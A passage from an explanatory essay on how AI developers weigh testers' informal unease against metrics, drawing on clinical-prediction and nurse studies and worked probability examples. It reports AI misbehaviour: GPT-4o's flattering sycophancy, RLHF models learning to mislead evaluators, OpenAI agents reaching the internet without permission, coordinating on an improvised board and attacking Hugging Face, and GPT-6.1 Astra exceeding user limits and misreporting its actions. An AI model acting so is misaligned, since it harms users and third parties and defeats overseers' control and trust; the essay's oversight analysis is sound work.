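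State officials have since asked for more specific information. On 17 September, New York's attorney general asked workers to report dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes the confidential website her office set up for them. When California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, its attorney general also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. His office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

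It's too early to say how well SB 53's reporting channels work. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, which protects the people who make them but also hides the results. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general to produce an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027.

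## Deciding how much weight an informal report deserves

Once the clerk's colleague has found the conversations she reported, he still has to judge how likely a serious problem is. That is harder when a tester says only that a new model feels off. Psychologists and medical researchers have spent decades measuring how often experts' impressions are right. The psychologists' results are discouraging, but the medical results are much less so.

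### Expert judgement against fixed rules

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In the clinical method, an expert looks at the facts of a case and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a formula or table turns the facts into a prediction, the same way every time. Researchers compare the two by using both to make predictions about the same people and seeing which predictions come true.

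*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole in Pennsylvania. Parole suits a comparison of the two methods because officials can judge whether a prisoner is safe to release, a formula can make the same prediction from his record, and a few years later anyone can count the mistakes.

Meehl found about 20 comparisons of experts with rules, and the rules usually did at least as well. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that later studies overwhelmingly supported this finding. By then William Grove and colleagues had collected 136 studies from many fields for a review published in 2000. According to Meehl, the experts' informal method was more accurate in no more than 5% of them. The rules' average lead was modest, about 10%, and the two methods did about equally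 well in nearly half of the studies. But a formula is inexpensive and isn't affected by fatigue, so a tie is a fairly good reason to use the formula.

In an early study of patients receiving shock therapy, an equation predicted their progress much better than the psychiatric staff did, even though its inputs were the kind of vague impressions the staff formed every day. So the staff had noticed useful things about their patients but were bad at combining them. An AI company could apply this by having each tester rate their unease from 0 to 4 and deciding in advance how to combine the ratings, instead of having testers form an overall view in a meeting.

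The psychologist Gordon Allport objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right that somebody may know something about the delinquent that the 80% figure doesn't reflect. Without that knowledge, though, 80% is still the best estimate.

Meehl accepted that extra knowledge can justify overruling a formula. In his example, which psychologists call the broken leg, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. It would be sensible to ignore the formula, which omits broken legs because they are too rare to affect the statistics.

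People who can overrule a formula may do so too often because they see exceptions in ordinary cases. Suppose a formula for yes-or-no predictions is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert overrules it in 10. If she chooses those cases no better than at random, on average she corrects two mistakes and spoils eight right answers, so the number of correct predictions falls from 80 to 74. She improves on the formula only if it would have been wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules.

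The professor's broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because anyone can check it and it nearly settles the matter. The same is true of the clerk's report. The customer signed for the parcel and the assistant refunded it without checking, so the refund was wrong whatever the satisfaction rating. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is hard to check and settles little, so an overseer should treat it as a reason to look for stronger evidence of that kind.

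Meehl's result also has limits when applied to AI. Researchers can write a formula for parole because they have records of whether thousands of former prisoners reoffended, but they have no such records for a kind of misbehaviour that first appeared last week. In all these comparisons, a researcher had also already chosen what to predict, so they don't show that a formula would have identified signed-for parcels as something to ask about.

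### Nurses' worry as an early warning

Hospital nurses are in a similar position to a tester who works alongside a dashboard. They regularly measure each patient's vital signs, such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature, and many hospitals combine these into an early warning score. If the score is high, staff call a doctor or an emergency team. Some hospitals also let nurses call because they are worried about a patient, whatever the score.

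Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies to find out what nurses mean by worry. They found 37 signs, which they grouped under ten headings. Many were quite specific, such as noisy breathing, cold feet or a patient who keeps trying to get out of bed. One heading was for nurses who knew something was wrong but couldn't explain why. Worry sometimes came before any change in vital signs. Douw and colleagues described it as unclear whether letting nurses call for help because of worry alone improves patients' outcomes. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, still thought the meaning of worry was not always clear.

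To measure how accurate worry is, researchers have to record it before anyone knows the outcome. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever it changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was getting worse. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

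The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who didn't know the nurse's score looked at each one. In 380 cases (77%), at least two of them agreed that the patient was deteriorating. The reviewers confirmed 79% of the deteriorations identified by nurses with more than a year's experience, compared with 68% for newer nurses. These figures don't show how many deteriorations the nurses missed, because the reviewers looked only at patients whom a nurse had flagged.

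Romero-Brufau and colleagues also compared worry with transfers to intensive care in the next 24 hours. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8, which means that it was 17.8 times as likely before a transfer as it was otherwise. Multiplying the odds of an event by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. On an average day a patient had a 0.15% chance of transfer, so the new odds were

0.0015 × 17.8 = 0.027, or a chance of about 2.6%.

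This is a big increase, but more than 97% of those "very worried" scores weren't followed by a transfer within a day. Whether to call them false alarms depends on what the worry was about. Many of these patients were getting worse but then recovered on the ward.

The nurses may also have caused some of the 17.8 themselves. When their worry rose to 2 or more during a shift, they contacted a doctor or another senior clinician at least 93% of the time, and that conversation may have led to the transfer. Similarly, if a tester's unease about some models makes an AI company search them more thoroughly, the company will find more faults in those models, even if her unease doesn't indicate which models have more faults.

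A smaller Belgian study, *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale with the National Early Warning* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024), compared nurses' ratings with a vital-sign score. The nurses rated nine signs, such as restlessness, a staring gaze or a change in skin colour, and added up the ratings. Within a day, 10 of the 313 patients died, needed a resuscitation call or went unexpectedly to intensive care.

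| Method | Patients flagged | Emergencies caught (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' intuition scale | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| Vital-sign score | 11 | 3 | 8 |

The nurses' scale caught three times as many emergencies but also raised nearly three times as many false alarms. Because there were only ten emergencies, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The scale also combines intuition with a formula. A nurse judges whether the patient looks restless, and then simple addition and a fixed threshold determine whether to raise the alarm, much as in the shock-therapy equation.

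A larger Dutch study, *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017), found weaker support for relying on worry alone. It followed 3,522 surgical patients, of whom 102 died unexpectedly or went unexpectedly to intensive or high-dependency care. The vital-sign score had an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a patient who had an emergency above one who didn't) of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for nurses' worry. Combining the vital-sign score with nine signs of worry raised the AUROC to 0.91, so the nurses had noticed something that the score left out. Worry was also more common before an emergency even when vital signs had changed only slightly, which is when a threshold is least useful.

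On three surgical wards, nurses expressed worry on 605 (3%) of the 18,727 occasions when a patient's measurements were normal, according to *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018). They called a doctor on 62 of those 605 occasions, and more than half of the calls led to treatment that the patient needed. That is a good result for patients with normal measurements, and it is evidence against some hospital managers' fear that nurses will call doctors for nothing. It doesn't show how often worry was right, because nobody called a doctor on the other 543 occasions.

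The two Dutch results suggest how to use an informal signal alongside a metric. Nurses' worry did slightly worse than the score when it replaced the score but was clearly useful when added to it, and nurses filtered their worries before raising them with anyone.

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* notes that nurses can find it hard to justify a concern based on subtle signs when the vital signs haven't changed. *Nurses as guardians of time* describes CONCERN, a system that infers nurses' concern from patterns in their record-keeping and produces a risk score. The parcel company could similarly count how often its clerks open the delivery record after the assistant has closed a case. A clerk who has stopped trusting the assistant might start doing this before she reports a concern.

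### When an AI tester is like a nurse

Romero-Brufau and colleagues attribute nurses' accuracy to two conditions that help people learn to recognise patterns: repeated, attentive observation of the same kind of thing, and quick, consistent feedback on whether they were right. A nurse who worries about a patient in the morning usually knows by the next day whether the worry was justified.

The clerk meets both conditions, because she handles disputed deliveries all week and can open the record and see the signature. A tester who checks whether code runs is in a similar position.

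Somebody who feels that a new model is subtly dishonest may never find out whether she is right, and she can't have a year's experience of a model that finished training last week. Her experience of earlier models helps if the new one fails in similar ways, but models change more from year to year than human bodies do, and a change in training can produce faults that none of the earlier models had.

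A developer can supply some of the missing feedback. Before each launch, testers could write down how likely they think a serious fault is to emerge within a month, and the developer could later show them how accurate their estimates were. Serious faults are rare, so it might take years to learn whose warnings deserve the most attention. Asking about smaller, more common faults would give an answer sooner.

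Knowing one case well may partly make up for a lack of general experience. Monash Health's *Trust the parents* describes an Australian study of 73,845 visits by children to an emergency department, which asked parents whether they thought their child was getting worse. Parents' concern was more strongly associated with admission to intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to* is a little more cautious, saying that parents' concern was as strongly associated with serious illness as abnormal vital signs were. Most parents have seen far fewer sick children than a nurse has, but they know how their own child normally behaves. A customer who has given an AI system the same job every Friday for six months has a similar advantage over a professional tester who first used the system yesterday.

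### Models that have learned to please

Training can change a language model in ways that reassure the people judging it, somewhat as if a patient's illness adapted to make the nurse feel better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they preferred. If people prefer a wrong answer because it sounds right, the training encourages that too.

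In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people under ordinary RLHF, when nobody intends it. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, then compared their verdicts with the known correct answers. Some people judged answers to reading-comprehension questions and others judged computer programs.

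Wen and colleagues report that after RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their work was correct but no better at doing the work. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

The experiment used 2024 models and people in a hurry, so an overseer shouldn't apply those percentages to a current model or to an expert with plenty of time. The underlying problem has since appeared in a product used by millions of people. Many of them liked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, although its responses were too agreeable and flattering.

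When developers have trained a model to win approval, a tester's approval is weaker evidence than it looks. Unease can become weaker evidence too. If the training makes a faulty model more reassuring, fewer testers will notice the fault, and those who do feel uneasy will more often be reacting to something harmless. Testers can protect themselves by checking facts that the model's manner can't change, so an overseer should find out what a satisfied tester checked.

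### Updating on testers' unease

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference a few uneasy testers should make. Suppose 5% of a developer's new versions have a serious fault, and eight testers try each version without discussing it. Each tester has a 30% chance of feeling uneasy if there is a fault and a 10% chance if there isn't.

The chance that at least two of the eight feel uneasy is one minus the chance that none or exactly one does:

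with a fault: 1 − 0.7^8 − 8 × 0.3 × 0.7^7 = 0.745

without a fault: 1 − 0.9^8 − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9^7 = 0.187

Out of 1,000 new versions, 50 have a serious fault, and about 37 of those make at least two testers uneasy. About 178 of the 950 versions without a serious fault do too. The chance that a version with two or more uneasy testers has a serious fault is therefore 37 ÷ (37 + 178), or about 17%. This is more than triple the original 5%, but such a version still probably has no serious fault.

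Now suppose the evaluation suite finds no fault. A suite that rarely detects this kind of fault might pass 70% of faulty versions and 95% of sound ones. About 26 of the 37 faulty versions would pass, along with 169 of the 178 sound ones, so the chance of a fault falls only to 26 ÷ 195, or 13%. If the suite detects the fault 90% of the time, only about 4 faulty versions pass, and the chance falls to about 2%.

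In both cases the launch meeting would hear that the suite was clean. An overseer needs to know whether the suite has a test that would have caught the problem the testers describe. If nobody thought of the problem until a tester felt uneasy, the suite probably resembles the weaker example. The calculation also assumes that the suite is no worse at detecting faults that testers find hard to notice than at detecting other faults, but a very subtle fault might escape both the suite and the testers.

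The 17% is the right answer for somebody who knows only that at least two testers were uneasy. An overseer who knows the exact number can do better:

| Uneasy testers out of eight | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 61% |

If eight testers each had a fair chance of noticing a fault and only one is uneasy, the fault is less likely than it was before anyone tested the model, because the other seven noticed nothing. A manager who hears only from the uneasy tester could easily conclude the opposite. This problem is worse with users' complaints, since nobody knows how many people used the system, looked carefully and had nothing to report. But if the fault affects only conversations in Thai and only one tester speaks Thai, hers is the only opinion that matters, because the others had little chance of noticing it.

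If a model has learned to please, testers' silence is also weaker evidence that it is sound. Suppose the model is so reassuring that a faulty version has only a 15% chance of making each tester uneasy, instead of 30%, while the chance for a sound version stays at 10%. If none of eight testers is uneasy, the probability of a fault falls from 5% to 3.2%, instead of to 0.7%. If two or more are uneasy, it rises to about 9%, instead of 17%.

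The rate of serious faults in new versions matters at least as much as the testers' unease. If only 1% of new versions have a serious fault, two or more uneasy testers raise the chance to about 4%. If 20% do, the same unease raises it to 50%. A developer can estimate this rate from its past launches, though it may have few, and should use a higher rate for a version it trained in a new way. Two people who agree about the testers may still disagree about a launch because they have different estimates of how often such launches go wrong.

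These results assume that the testers form their opinions separately. Suppose that before one launch in five, a rumour spreads that the new model is bad, and it always makes at least two testers uneasy, whether or not it is true. The chance of an alarm rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.745 = 0.796 with a fault and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.187 = 0.350 without one. When two or more testers are uneasy, the chance of a fault is now 11% instead of 17%.

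Copying can cause larger errors when people count how many testers are uneasy. If exactly two of the eight testers are uneasy, but the second is only repeating what the first told her, the company has independent opinions from only seven testers, one of whom is uneasy. The chance of a serious fault is then 3.4% instead of 9.5%, which is below the original 5%. If all eight testers report unease and reached that view separately, the chance is 99.7%. If seven of them are repeating the eighth, it is 14%, the same as for one tester working alone.

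Agreement among testers can also hide a fault. If a respected colleague says at lunch that the new model is wonderful, a tester with doubts may keep quiet. An easy remedy is for each tester to write down her rating and her best example before she talks to the others, and to say later if a colleague changed her mind. If two testers independently choose the same odd conversation, the overseer has much better evidence than if they had discussed it first.

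## Deciding when numbers and reports disagree

In the example of the uneasy testers and the clean evaluation suite, the chance of a serious fault was 13% with a weak suite and 2% with a strong one. The decision to launch also depends on how much harm the fault would do and the downsides of waiting. OpenAI faced this kind of decision over GPT-4o in April 2025, and later published an unusually detailed account of how it made the wrong choice.

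### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT by combining several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (pleasing users by flattering them or endorsing their doubts, anger or rash plans).

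Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | Whether the model was sycophantic, since no release test tracked that |
| A/B test | The small group who tried the update seemed to like it | Why they liked it |
| Expert testers | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style | What exactly was wrong |

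OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Some of its researchers were also working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

More thumbs-up clicks couldn't have settled the question, because people click for flattering answers as well as useful ones. If a new version wins 55% of side-by-side comparisons, a larger test makes that figure more certain but doesn't show why people preferred that version. OpenAI had also trained the update on the same kind of click, so a good A/B result partly confirmed that the training had worked and wasn't an independent check on what the model had learned.

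Winning an A/B test can even be a bad sign. Suppose the fault is flattery, and that 90% of flattering versions would win the test, compared with 60% of sound ones. In the earlier example, about 37 faulty versions and 178 sound ones made at least two testers uneasy. About 33 of the faulty ones and 107 of the sound ones would win, so a winner has a 24% chance (33 ÷ 140) of being faulty, up from 17% before the test.

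OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' impressions, but launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

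OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a few days were enough for the fault to reach a great many of them.

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's personality, as well as over invented facts and deception. It committed to acting on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before launch and to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.

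### Whether OpenAI overruled its testers

In a blog post about OpenAI's account of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had tried the model. OpenAI similarly called the launch the wrong decision and said the testers had noticed a problem that its metrics didn't detect.

But the testers hadn't said that the model was sycophantic. On a more sympathetic reading, the people at the launch meeting had to weigh a vague complaint about style against many good results. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. He adds that odd models are common, that it can be very hard to work out what makes one odd, and that AI researchers are used to trusting what they can measure.

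Both readings fit the published facts. The complaint about tone was more relevant than it sounds, because flattery is largely a matter of tone. A colleague could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and sent the same messages to the old version. That might have revealed the sycophancy within a day or two.

OpenAI's account omits how often testers had said the same about updates that turned out to be fine. If they found something slightly off in every version, their unease was weak evidence and the decision was more reasonable than it now looks. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. The remark is a good reason to check what the data measures, but it's too strong as a rule for launches, since many of the users who thought in 2023 that GPT-4 was losing its abilities seem to have been mistaken.

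### Comparing the fault with the delay

Let p be the chance of a serious fault, H the harm it would do if the developer launched now, and D the cost of delay. If the delay is long enough to find and fix the fault, waiting pays when

p × H > D, which is the same as H ÷ D > 1 ÷ p.

With the unrounded chances from the earlier example, the harm has to be more than about 7.5 times as bad as the delay when the chance is 13%, and more than about 46 times as bad when it is 2%.

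Suppose each week's delay in launching the parcel company's new version costs £5,000 in staff time it would have saved. A fault like the last one would cause 500 wrongful refunds a week, at about £35 each. If the company took four weeks to notice, it would lose 4 × 500 × £35 = £70,000, or 14 times the cost of a week's delay. If the chance of such a fault is 13%, the expected loss from launching is about £9,300, which is more than the £5,000 cost of waiting a week, so the company should wait. It should launch if the chance is 2%, because the expected loss is then about £1,500.

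An investigation may also fail to find the fault. If s is the chance that it succeeds, waiting is worthwhile when p × s × H > D. With s at 50%, the harm has to be about 15 times the cost of delay when p is 13%, and over 90 times when p is 2%. Even when p is 13%, the parcel company's week of investigation would then save about £4,700 on average, slightly less than the £5,000 it would cost.

The company could also give the new version to 10% of its customers for a week. It would give up £4,500 of savings, and a fault would cost it £1,750 in refunds. Those customers would make about 200 false complaints, of which a faulty version would accept about 60 and the original about 10, so the company would almost certainly notice a fault. With a 13% chance of a fault, the expected cost is £4,500 + 0.13 × £1,750, or about £4,700, roughly half that of launching to everybody. This works well here because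 the clerk has already told the company what to count. A small release is much less useful when nobody can say what the fault might be.

Being able to withdraw a model quickly also reduces H, but only for harm that stops once the model is withdrawn. If a user acted on rash advice from GPT-4o on the Saturday, restoring the old version on the Monday didn't undo any resulting harm.

People at a launch meeting can also disagree about whose losses to count. The developer bears the loss from a delay, while users and outsiders suffer much of the harm from a bad launch. A developer that counts a tenth of that harm, and sees a 13% chance of it, would wait only if the full harm were more than about 75 times the loss from delay. This is a good reason to give part of the decision to somebody who doesn't lose by waiting.

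None of these quantities will be precise, but rough values are often enough. If the problem could do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, the developer should investigate at a probability of 2% as well as at 13%, so it need not settle which figure is right. OpenAI has not published estimates for GPT-4o, but it expected the update to be fairly subtle, which suggests that users would have lost little by waiting another week.

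### Three policies for a launch

A developer can decide in advance what to do when testers object to a model that has passed its tests. It can follow the metrics, let any expert stop the launch, or investigate the concern for a fixed period.

The earlier example allows a rough comparison of the policies. Of 1,000 new versions, 50 have a serious fault. The weak suite correctly fails 15 of those 50 and wrongly fails about 48 of the 950 sound versions. Suppose that under every policy a failed suite stops the launch, and that a week's investigation finds half of the faults it looks for and never rejects a sound version.

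| Policy | Faulty versions launched | Sound versions stopped | Sound versions delayed by a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics decide | 35 | 48 | 0 |
| Any one of eight testers can stop a launch | 2 | about 560 | 0 |
| Two uneasy testers buy a week | 22 | 48 | 169 |

Deciding by metrics alone is quick and consistent, but it fails when nobody has measured the behaviour, as with GPT-4o. Under this rule, 35 of the 50 faulty versions launch, whatever the testers think.

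If any one tester can stop a launch, almost no faulty versions are released, but most sound versions are blocked too. I doubt any company would keep such a rule unmodified for long.

Managers would start choosing testers who rarely object, and testers would keep their doubts to themselves if they knew that one remark could end months of work.

If a concern delays a launch for investigation instead of vetoing it, 22 faulty versions still launch, but the disruption is much smaller. The developer investigates 195 versions and finds 13 faults, or one for every 15 weeks of delay. If one uneasy tester were enough to trigger an investigation, instead of two, the developer would find only three or four more faults, with about 100 more weeks of delay for each. The veto stops 20 more faulty versions than the two-tester rule does, but it also stops about 26 sound ones for each of those. A veto could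 be worthwhile for a fault that might help somebody build a weapon, but hardly for an irritating tone.

The week can also go wrong in ways the table leaves out. It may be too short to reveal a fault that appears only in long sessions, or the staff may look only for evidence that nothing is wrong. The developer also has to decide beforehand what happens if the week ends without an answer. Launching by default lets a manager who dislikes the concern wait it out, while holding by default lets a concern block the launch just because it is hard to investigate. A sensible compromise is to hold the launch when the possible harm is severe or permanent, and otherwise to launch to a small group.

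In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns stop a launch, but didn't specify how many testers must raise concerns, who decides or how long an investigation should last. An outsider would therefore find it hard to tell whether the company had kept its promise.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

A company can also have good warnings from both people and monitors and fail to act on them. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face records earlier signs of related behaviour by its agents:

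| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using the board in late June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool, then the staff who traced its alert | Suspicious network activity by agents in a hacking evaluation, which were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
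| 5 July | Monitoring systems, after an internal service failed | Signs that agents had compromised the service | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI investigated its own agents after an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it connected them with the attack and told Hugging Face. The California attorney general's complaint instead alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

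One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states less exactly that OpenAI knew. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The staff who traced the June alert had also found the board, so at least two groups had seen it by then.

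The on-call advice of 27 June is easy to condemn in hindsight, but the alert may have looked routine at the time, since agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to attack things. Still, pausing a single evaluation causes little disruption. If the possible harm was 1,000 times as bad as a pause, a 0.1% chance of it was enough to justify pausing.

OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". Neither says that an earlier response would have prevented the attack. Outsiders have little to check these accounts against, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, for example,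 takes its account of the May and June warnings from OpenAI's report.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new rule on alerts. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule allows a short time to investigate a concern and makes pausing the default. Staff would need a reason to continue an evaluation like the one on 27 June, when they had needed a reason to stop.

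The 30-minute limit applies to the monitors' most severe alerts. For employees' own concerns, like those of late May, OpenAI promises in its technical report a protocol with set levels of severity, named teams and clear authority to pause work or approve its restart. The report gives no deadline for these concerns, so a team's observation might still sit unread for weeks.

The new arrangements require extra computing and have delayed training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and left its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

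Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity with its expanded monitoring, the system alerted staff more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, since the company had already used the incident to improve its monitors. A September case is better evidence because it was new. A model in training reached the live internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

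OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which cites a policy statement OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. The statement also describes a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but somebody still has to decide to give that instruction.

### Judgement where tests no longer separate models

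Sometimes the numbers stop being informative, so they don't conflict with the reports. Anthropic tests whether its models could do AI research without much human help. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of these tests when Anthropic assessed it in February 2026. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task. The task's threshold was 100-fold, and the card associated 300-fold with about 40 hours of expert work. A result so far above the threshold neither rules out a dangerous ability nor establishes one. Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone".

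METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 had already listed a survey among its tests of autonomy, but more depended on the answers for Opus 4.6.

There's a good case for asking these people, because they use the model for real research every day and soon find out whether its work was any good. Nurses' judgement became reliable under the same conditions. But these people also work for the company that wants to release the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worried about groupthink and social pressure and noted that only 11 of the 16 gave a strong signal at first.

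Sixteen employees is also a small sample. If 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/16)). As with testers, their answers are less informative if they have discussed the model with each other first. A survey would also be more useful if staff listed specific tasks that the model had completed or failed.

METR could compare the survey with other evidence, including its own time-horizon estimates and its impressions of the model in public use. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and concluded in November that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR was free to reach its own conclusions,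 but accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its processes and data, similar to what its own risk teams have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The outside evaluators would still have to use judgement, but their jobs wouldn't depend on the launch.

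OpenAI faced a different kind of decision with GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had found a difference between the model and its predecessor, and the company had to judge how much it mattered. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

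On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model is of little use if it stops at every obstacle, but it may do things nobody authorised if it never stops. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 and look for the cause of the problem.

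Withholding a more capable model shortly before its launch is a sacrifice, and it suggests OpenAI now gives behaviour more weight than it did in April 2025. It doesn't show that the company has kept its promise about qualitative signals, because this time its own tests had found the fault. OpenAI was also under investigation over its agents' attacks, so releasing another model that went beyond its instructions would have been unusually risky for the company.

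### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

European regulators have tried to make some of this judgement a formal duty. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which independent experts drafted, applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or recall them began a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

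Besides running fixed tests, companies that sign the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market, explaining how they identified, analysed and reduced its most serious risks. The Code also suggests that they clearly assign responsibility for overseeing those risks, involving senior managers where appropriate. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, companies must report a serious incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach.

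Signatories also commit to estimating how likely and how severe each serious risk is, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. These estimates are the p and H in the decision rule. If a developer writes them down before a launch, a regulator can question them afterwards, even if both are rough guesses.

The Next Web points out that the duty to report incidents begins only once a model is on the market. This leaves a large gap, since an unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. A five-day deadline also helps little when a developer takes a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

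The Code also requires independent evaluators, but a company can skip them if it can't find a qualified one or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That comparison is based on benchmark results and on features such as the model's architecture. An update like GPT-4o's could do well in the comparison, because OpenAI's evaluations had looked good and the fault was in how the model treated people.

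## Turning a reported problem into a measurement

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy to its release process. Somebody first had to decide which answers count as sycophantic, because no test can measure whether a model "feels slightly off".

### From the clerk's message to a release test

The parcel company has a smaller version of the same job. It could turn the clerk's message into a test in eight steps:

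1. Collect examples. Staff start with the clerk's four conversations and search for more, including some that look similar but in which the assistant behaved well.
2. Define the behaviour and its boundaries. The assistant fails if it pays or promises a refund that the delivery record contradicts. Sympathising with the customer doesn't count, and neither does a refund when the record itself is wrong.
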